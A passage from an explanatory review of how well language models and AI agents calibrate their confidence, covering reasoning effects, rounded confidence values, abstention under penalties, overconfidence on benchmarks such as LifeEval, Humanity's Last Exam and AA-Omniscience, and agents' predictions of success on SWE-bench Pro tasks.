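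Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. They measured discrimination with a ratio that is 0 for a random ordering of answers and 1 for a perfect one. On about 3,900 general-knowledge questions, one Qwen model's token probabilities scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. When the researchers replaced every mention of the final answer in the reasoning with a blank marker and recalculated the probability of the same answer, the score rose to 0.475. Blanking an equal number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.210, so most of the drop came from mentions of the answer in the reasoning.

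Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length does not explain why reasoning raised confidence. Token probabilities also rose for wrong answers. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning makes language models more confident, especially when they are wrong.

Other forms of confidence can benefit from reasoning. According to *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than their non-reasoning counterparts because they adjust it as they work through a problem. Welch and colleagues recommend using agreement among repeated answers as the measure of confidence. In their tests, the score for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684 on visual mathematics problems when the model reasoned, but fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on photographs of cat and dog breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy. Agreement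 seems to work best where a problem has several steps that can go wrong in different ways.

### Rounded numbers

The few confidence values that chatbots use are mostly round numbers. Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death and to state the probability that the prediction was within a given number of years of the true age. Non-reasoning models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their responses, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities in the study were multiples of 5%.

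How often a model's confidence figures are multiples of 5% depends on the task as well as the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave multiples of 5% in 18% of its lifespan forecasts, about the share expected if the forecasts were spread evenly across whole percentages. When it rated how likely supplied answers were to be correct, every figure was a multiple of 5%.

Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a confidence value by at most 2.5 percentage points, so it can't explain large calibration errors. The bigger problem is that many answers end up tied. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%.

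A company might want to keep the labels above some confidence level and have people check the rest. With this model, people could check 23.6% of the sentences, and the other labels would be 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, they would have to check 39.7%, because no confidence value gives a cutoff between those two shares.

The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues tested uses the probabilities of the digits the model could have written. For a two-digit percentage,

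confidence = Σ_d 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d × P(units digit = d)

where *d* runs from 0 to 9. Suppose a model writes "95", but the first digit had a 70% probability of being 9 and a 30% probability of being 8, and the second an 80% probability of being 5 and a 20% probability of being 0. The tens contribute 87 and the units 4, so the confidence becomes 91%. The formula is an approximation, because it uses only the units probabilities that follow the tens digit actually written.

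On the film reviews, the number of distinct confidence values rose from 8 to 630, and the company in the example could reach 98% accuracy by sending 28.1% of the sentences to people. Across four datasets, however, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The method separates tied answers but does not reduce overconfidence. It also requires token probabilities, which many services do not provide.

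Ties can distort the evaluation too. A common measure for this kind of filtering is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are removed. If a method produces only a few confidence values, researchers have to fill in the curve between them. Some draw straight lines, which assumes cut-offs that the method doesn't offer. Steps use only the cut-offs available. One method measured agreement among four repeated answers, which can produce at most four levels of confidence. It ranked first of five methods with straight lines, scoring 0.808, but last with steps, scoring 0.683.

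### Do models act on the confidence they state?

A user might expect a model that states 50% confidence to behave as if it could easily be wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a framework called RiskEval. They told ten models that a right answer would earn one point, abstaining would earn nothing and a wrong answer would cost λ points, with λ as high as 100. A model with probability *c* of being right can expect c − λ(1 − c) points from answering. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

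c > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence also stayed the same, as it should, because a penalty does not change whether an answer is right. The clearest mismatch was in OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test in many subjects. With penalties of 10 or more, its stated confidence averaged 51%, far below the threshold for answering, but its choices matched the rule in only 19% of cases.

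Some failures in the experiment were of a different kind. Qwen3-Next-Thinking's stated confidence on the same test was 94%, which is above the threshold for a penalty of 10, and its ECE was 0.82. In many cases it lost points because its stated confidence was far too high, so acting on that confidence would not have prevented the loss.

The prompt may also have encouraged models to answer rather than abstain, because it told them to "provide your best answer". Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use confidence in deciding whether to abstain, which changed little, but the prompt still asked for a best answer.

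Kumaran and colleagues got a different result with four other models. Besides measuring token probabilities, they showed each model its own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten options, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". When a model gave a lower rating, it was more likely to decline the same question when later given that option. This held in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token probability and question difficulty.

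The ratings could not have caused those decisions directly, because the researchers collected them separately and the models did not see them when deciding. More likely, the rating and the decision both draw on the same internal activity. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers could partly predict both stated confidence and token probability from the model's activity just before it answered.

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, telling them to decline if they were less than, say, 70% confident. The models abstained more at higher thresholds. RiskEval gave only the penalty, so its models had to work out the threshold themselves, which may account for part of the difference. But the models did not always follow a stated threshold. At a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o was too cautious and declined half the time even when its recalibrated token probability was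 80%. Gemma hardly ever declined at thresholds below 80% until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and chose the best one.

The two studies suggest that a model's stated confidence gives some information about what it will do, but that users can't count on the model to act on that confidence. A developer can apply the threshold in software outside the model. When Wang and colleagues did this using stated confidence, all ten models scored better on Humanity's Last Exam. But with penalties of 10 or more, every score was still below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. On easy school mathematics, the threshold slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score because the model stated 81% confidence in answers that were nearly always right.

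## How overconfident are language models on question benchmarks?

Most language models are overconfident on most question benchmarks, but the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and sometimes its direction, depends on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues found an average gap of nine points, which combines underconfidence of 12 points on reading comprehension with overconfidence of 25 points on logic puzzles.

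### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Six are chat models (Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1), and five are marketed by their developers as reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3). Developers have since released much stronger models, so the study is better evidence about the pattern of errors than about how large the errors are today.

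The averages below give each of the eleven models equal weight. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Question set | Task | Questions used (of total) | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 995 (1,000) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 (206) | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 (3,270) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
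| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 86 (230) | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Guessing age at death | 751 (808) | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers | 1,790 (2,000) | 69% | 52% | +17 |

Weighting these results by the number of questions gives 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, instead of the reported 88% and 79%, but the gap is nine points either way. The size of the gap depends on the mix of questions. BoolQ and HaluEval supply two thirds of them, and the models were overconfident on both. If each question set counted equally, the gap would be seven points. With only SciQ and SAT-EN, the models would have appeared underconfident.

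The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four (DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the two Geminis) solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles. The other seven solved only 37% on average, with a mean confidence of 78%. On reading comprehension, those seven got 93% right, 56 points more, but their mean confidence was almost the same, at 80%.

OpenAI's o3 was hardly overconfident on any of the six question sets. Its confidence was two points above its accuracy on HaluEval, equal to it on LifeEval, and below it on the other four sets, by as much as 22 points on reading comprehension. Claude Sonnet 4, also a reasoning model, gave the answers supplied in HaluEval a mean confidence of 96%, but only 52% of them were right.

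The researchers dropped responses that they could not parse, responses that gave zero confidence to every option, and 54 responses that hedged with phrases such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions that all eleven models had answered usably. This removed 16% of the questions overall but 63% of the logic puzzles. If long, difficult puzzles were more likely to produce garbled output, the remaining puzzles are easier than the full set, and the models may be more overconfident on logic puzzles than the results show. The 54 hedged responses are too few to affect the averages much, although they included some of the clearest expressions of doubt.

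### LifeEval

Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, the age-at-death test mentioned earlier, which keeps the task the same and varies only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and the age they have reached. The permitted error, or radius, is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and a wider radius makes the question easier.

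The researchers scored the guesses against life tables from the US Social Security Administration, which give the chance of dying at each age. For a guess of *k* years with radius *r*, about a person of sex *s* who has reached age *a*, the probability of being right is

p(k, r | a, s) = Σᵢ Sᵢ(a, s) × qᵢ(s), for every age *i* from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that such a person survives to age *i*, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Their product is the chance of dying at age *i*, and the sum covers every age within the radius.

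LifeEval compares each confidence directly with a probability. Michael and colleagues originally planned to score guesses as right or wrong, and they report the change. The probabilities are approximate because the tables use death rates for 2022, and a person who is 25 today may face lower rates later.

The models guessed well. Their guesses would have been right about 53% of the time, compared with 56.8% on average for the best possible guesses. The models' confidence was much less accurate. With a radius of one year, they were overconfident, with a mean confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, they were underconfident, with a mean confidence of 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

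This is the hard-easy effect, which psychologists first documented in people, who are overconfident on hard tasks and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points and confidence by 46. Linear interpolation between these two results makes confidence and true probability equal at about 66%. The same models would therefore look overconfident on a version of LifeEval with a lower average chance of success, and underconfident on a version with a higher one.

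### Reasoning models and chat models

The reasoning models were far better calibrated on LifeEval than the chat models, although their guesses were only slightly better:

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Mean probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation between confidence and probability of being right | 0.94 | 0.48 |

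The hard-easy slope measures how much overconfidence grows as the best achievable score falls. The slope is about 0 if a model's confidence falls point for point with that score, and about 1 if its confidence stays the same regardless of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it was about as confident on the hardest questions as on the easiest, with a mean confidence of 80%.

A hard-easy effect and general overconfidence can occur separately. Claude Sonnet 4 had a moderate hard-easy slope of 0.327 but was underconfident by four points on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was overconfident by ten points despite a smaller slope of 0.192.

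Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from having memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used a language model to check the written reasoning for signs of this. They found strong evidence in 71% to 72% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and in half of those from o3, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the two Claude Sonnet models showed almost no strong evidence of it. Among responses with no evidence of memorisation, the two Sonnets had slopes of 0.177 and 0.264, against an average of 0.728 for the chat models.

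### Is the hard-easy effect a bias?

A hard-easy effect can appear even when a model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions in a test and a 30% chance on the other half. If it cannot distinguish the two halves and gives every answer 60% confidence, it is calibrated, because 60% of its answers are right. A researcher who sorts the questions by how often the model got them right will still find 30 points of overconfidence on the hard half and 30 points of underconfidence on the easy half.

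This is a case of regression to the mean, as in Moore and Healy's account of people who misjudge their quiz scores. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the effect in people and think it applies to language models too.

LifeEval allows a partial test. Dawid's criterion rules out sorting questions by their outcomes, and that sorting creates the effect in the imaginary example. LifeEval includes the radius in the question, so the model has the information it needs to recognise a hard one. Confidence of 34% where 10% is warranted is therefore real miscalibration by Dawid's criterion. Random noise in individual confidence ratings is also an unlikely cause, because most of it should average out over nearly 200 questions at each radius. The remaining explanation is that the model systematically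 adjusts its confidence too little when difficulty changes.

Regression towards the mean can explain a failure to adjust confidence, but if the models' confidence is drawn towards the average accuracy on the test, overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others should cancel out. They do cancel out for the reasoning models, whose mean confidence is within one point of their accuracy. The chat models' mean confidence exceeds their accuracy by almost 14 points, which this kind of regression does not explain.

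Even that excess might arise because a model's confidence is drawn towards the accuracy it typically achieves elsewhere, rather than because models generally overrate themselves. If that typical accuracy is 80%, the model will be overconfident on harder tests and underconfident on easier ones. The LifeEval results are consistent with either explanation.

If regression did explain the whole pattern, the overconfidence measured in language models would mostly reflect how hard researchers make their tests. Users would still get too much reassurance on the questions that most need checking. But lowering every confidence by nine points would be the wrong correction, because it would make the models more underconfident on easy questions.

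### A "Dunning-Kruger effect" in four models

The same problem affects *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026), which compares weak models with strong ones. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate their ability. Ghosh and Panday looked for it by asking four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, 24,000 trials in all. For each question, the model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

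| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +18.6 | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27.0 | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72.4 | 0.726 |

Ghosh and Panday conclude that poor performance is associated with overconfidence. But the gap they measure is confidence minus accuracy, so when every model's confidence is high, the least accurate model will have the largest gap. The pattern also depends heavily on Kimi K2. Among the other three models, the most accurate is not the best calibrated.

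Kimi K2's results are doubtful. Its accuracy was 6.6% on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks one of four endings for a passage, so random guessing would score about 25%. A fault in reading or grading the model's answers is a more likely explanation than low ability. Such a fault would make many correct answers look like extreme overconfidence.

Two of the reported standard deviations are also impossible. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings with mean *m* cannot have a standard deviation above √(m(100 − m)). Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean is 99.5, which makes the limit 7.1, but the reported value is 16.1. For Claude Haiku 4.5, with a mean of 86.0, the limit is 34.7 and the reported value is 41.0. Ghosh and Panday treat the 41.0 as a sign that Haiku adjusts its confidence to each question's difficulty.

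The results for individual benchmarks are more informative, if the grading of the other models is sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy ranged from 60% on trivia to 92% on science questions, but its mean confidence was 99.9% on both. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost perfectly calibrated on the science questions, with 93.7% confidence and 92.6% accuracy, but on trivia its confidence was 88.2% and its accuracy only 45.9%. Each model was thus much more overconfident on the harder questions, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect, and this finding does not depend on Kimi K2's results.

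### ConfidenceBench

Newer models do better on ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, which one of the researchers wrote without AI help. Fifty cover spatial reasoning, 50 cover precise arithmetic, 50 cover the exact wording of well-known books, and 50 cover details that only someone who had seen a particular object or event could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, and one human volunteer took the test with internet access and one minute per question.

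| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the fifteen models had a worse Brier score than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than most of the other models. Nearly all its confidence ratings were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and book wording. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

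ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin. Its Brier score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, and the difference in their ECE is smaller than the variation between Gemini's own runs. With only 200 questions, some of an ECE of 0.07 is also due to chance. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for chance to explain.

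More reasoning seemed to help. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The comparison with people is weaker, because one volunteer with a search engine is little evidence of human calibration in general.

On the "unknowable" questions, the models often gave 25% confidence, as they should for a blind guess among four options, but the better models were right far more often than that. Some of the wrong options may have been easy to rule out, for instance because few kiosks are the colour given. If so, the way the researcher wrote the questions partly explains the models' underconfidence on them.

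### Humanity's Last Exam

On much harder questions, strong models are still very overconfident. Models taking Humanity's Last Exam give a confidence score with each answer, and the organisers publish a calibration error alongside accuracy. This error is similar to ECE, except that the gap in each group is squared before averaging, and the square root is then taken. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online encyclopedia article about the test, reproduces results that Scale AI published in February 2026. The last column below is 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is the calibration error it would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

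| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error at constant 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but its calibration error was only four points lower than if it had claimed certainty on every answer. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, the difference was about 20 points. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 also fit the hard-easy effect. It was underconfident on ConfidenceBench, where it got 76% right, but had a calibration error of 46 points on this benchmark, where it got 34% right.

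In early 2025, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89% and reasoning models had errors above 70%, according to BestHub's *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ Benchmark*. Calibration error has since fallen, partly as an automatic result of higher accuracy. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have cut its error from 95% to 54% just by raising its accuracy from 5% to 46%.

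Errors in the answer key can also inflate the figures, because a correct, confident answer then counts as a confident mistake. The encyclopedia article cites a July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partly replicated this finding and has since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, runs the new version. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it still asks models for their confidence but reports only how many answers are right.

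### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis also runs its own test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, which records whether a model answers or abstains. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

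If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in these four categories, the two main measures besides accuracy are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. Because this total excludes correct answers, a very accurate model can have a high rate while making few mistakes.

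For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures, about 12%, is the share of wrong answers. Since 21% of its responses were not correct, its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. The table compares it with two imaginary models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 right or wrong |
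|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% | 13 |
| Model D (imaginary) | 20% | 30% | 50% | −10 | 38% | 60 |
| Model E (imaginary) | 5% | 4% | 91% | 1 | 4% | 44 |

Model D has a lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5.2 but gives two and a half times as many wrong answers. Model E has a very low rate because it declines almost every question, but nearly half the answers it gives are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest real rates are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows a lowest rate of 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, another very small model.

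So the hallucination rate measures willingness to abstain, and a perfectly calibrated model can have a high one. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in its answers to 90 questions and 40% confidence in its answers to ten more, and both figures are accurate. The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%, the same threshold as in RiskEval. If it answers the 90 questions and declines the other ten, it will get 72 right and 18 wrong. Its hallucination rate will be 64%, because it answered 18 of the 28 questions it didn't get right.

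Accuracy and the hallucination rate can also rise together from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5 on the older version of the test. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24% of all questions. The newer model attempted more questions, and its additional right and wrong answers cancelled out in the net score.

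Net scores on that version had improved greatly over the previous year. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 44. Scores on version 1.1 cannot be compared with these because Artificial Analysis replaced many questions and removed those most models could already answer.

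## Can AI agents tell whether their own work will succeed?

When a model answers a benchmark question, its confidence concerns one answer. An agent repairing a program may read dozens of files, change several and run many commands, and what matters is whether the finished work passes its tests. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines the confidence cₜ that an agent should state at step *t* as

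cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history up to that step (the instructions, the agent's actions and their results), and *Y* is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The paper uses confidence that the whole task will succeed, rather than confidence that the current step is correct, because a long task usually has many valid routes and only the final result gives a clear label.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step is an unreliable way to estimate its chance of completing the task. If a task had 50 steps, each step had a 98% chance of being right, and any mistake caused the task to fail, the chance of success would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The actual chance may be higher because agents can often notice and undo mistakes, or lower because a series of sensible steps can still solve the wrong problem.

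Outcomes are also usually all-or-nothing. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses a grading prompt for customer-service agents under which an agent fails if it completes only part of the task, skips a confirmation or takes an action the task did not ask for. An agent that does most of a job well still scores 0, so confidence based on how much of the work looks good will be too high.

### Predictions on 100 software tasks

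Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected predictions of success on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems from real software projects. A solution changes 107 lines in four files on average and counts as successful if it passes the tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the probability that the attempt had succeeded. It could read the project's files but not the test results.

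The table gives the estimates made before the work, after an ordinary review of the finished patch (the proposed code change), and after a review that looked for bugs.

| Model (tasks solved) | Estimate | Mean estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
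| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 (none reported) |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 (none reported) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

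The agents' mean estimates after the work exceeded their success rates by 34 to 55 percentage points. With 100 tasks, a success rate has a standard error of less than 5 points, so chance cannot explain gaps this large. Every Brier score in the table is above 0.25, so an agent that always estimated 50% would have scored better.

The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

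The tasks were hard for these models, and the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on hard tasks. The study therefore shows that the agents were severely overconfident on difficult programming work, but not that agents overrate their chances on every kind of task.

The weak discrimination is harder to fix. After an ordinary review, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, and both reported intervals include 0.5. The data are compatible with anything from no ability to tell which patches work to modest discrimination, with an AUROC of up to about 0.70.

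In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so favouritism towards their own work does not explain the overconfidence. Both models rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches a mean estimated chance of success of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%.

### Estimates before and during the work

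The estimates made before the work began used only the task description and the existing code, yet for all three models they distinguished successes from failures better, as measured by AUROC, than estimates made after an ordinary review. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. For a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the early estimate was 45% because the solution depended on knowing an exact setting name. The reviewer later found the patch's logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

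One example cannot show whether early estimates are better than late ones. The intervals for the two overlap heavily, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that the early estimate did better for all three models, but if timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the early estimate one time in eight.

At this stage, the models were usually wrong even when they agreed. All three predicted the same result on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

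The researchers also asked for estimates when a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps were complete:

| Model (tasks solved) | Mean estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of steps | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

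Confidence fell almost as much on successful runs as on failed ones, so a drop was of little use as a warning of failure. The mean estimates for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Gemini's AUROC improved, but Gemini had only 22 successes and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so the improvement may be due to chance.

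At the last of the three checks, GPT-5.2-Codex was overconfident by only 12 points and Claude was underconfident by 10. Their estimates separated successes from failures barely better than chance, even though both models had greatly improved their signed gap.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the fall. During the work, the agents were asked about signs of confusion, and the job they were judging was still unfinished. Claude's mean estimate was 17% at the three-quarter point and 61% with a finished patch to review. Both estimates covered the same tasks, but the agents saw different material and answered different questions.

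### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

In the bug-finding reviews, the agent had instructions to find problems, such as unusual cases the patch did not handle, before estimating the chance of success. This lowered the mean estimates by 12 to 15 points, and these estimates had the lowest ECE of the three kinds in the first table for every model. Among failed attempts, the share with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

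The search for bugs sometimes found a real one. One failed patch for the website Open Library added a missing field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later part of the program would still leave the field out, and estimated 25%.

Lowering every estimate by the same amount would also have improved ECE, because most attempts failed. To check whether the prompt did more than that, Kaddour and colleagues compared its effect on failed and successful attempts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so the prompt made the model less confident but no better at telling failures from successes. The difference was larger for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), which suggests that their reviewers had found real faults, but neither difference is statistically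 significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Of the reported AUROC intervals, only the one for Claude's bug-finding estimates lies entirely above 0.5, and its lower bound is 0.51.

Combining the early estimate with the ordinary review again improved either calibration or discrimination, but not both. Taking the lower of the two estimates reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 but left AUROC at 0.57. Taking the higher gave the model's best AUROC, 0.68, but also its worst overconfidence, 44 points.

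### An ECE of 0.01 after recalibration

For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which recalibrates estimates by fitting an S-shaped curve that relates them to outcomes. It cut ECE on the ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. This appears to remove nearly all of the overconfidence.

However, the paper doesn't mention testing the curve on separate tasks. If the researchers fitted and tested it on the same 100 tasks, a tiny ECE is almost guaranteed. Standard Platt scaling makes the mean recalibrated estimate equal the success rate in the fitting data, here 35%, which removes the signed gap. The original estimates barely separate successes from failures, so the fitted curve is nearly flat and the new estimates are all close to 35%.

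By a rough calculation, little information remains in the recalibrated estimates. If the estimates for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 means that about two thirds of the recalibrated estimates would lie between 29% and 42%. Their Brier score would be about 0.223, compared with 0.228 for giving every patch 35%. That constant estimate would have an ECE of zero on these tasks without any review of the patches.

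The error would be larger on new tasks. Even if the new tasks were equally hard, the success rates in two samples of 100 tasks would differ by about 5 percentage points on average, so a constant confidence equal to the first sample's success rate would have an expected ECE of about 0.05 on the second. If the new tasks were easier or harder, the error could be much larger.

A company could still use the recalibrated figure to plan for about a third of the patches working, but the figure would give it almost no help in choosing which ones to check. That choice requires better information about individual attempts, and some of that information may exist inside the model. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that models' internal activity predicted success on command-line, database and Python tasks more accurately than their outputs did. The three models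 were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the method needs access to internal activity, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Shopping, household and website tasks

Overconfidence also appears outside programming. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and four other models on five benchmarks. In three of them, agents shopped in a simulated store, did chores in a text-based household or used copies of real websites. The other two repeated the shopping and household tasks but left details out of half the requests. The study tested three prompting methods, each on 100 tasks per benchmark. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on every benchmark, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66.

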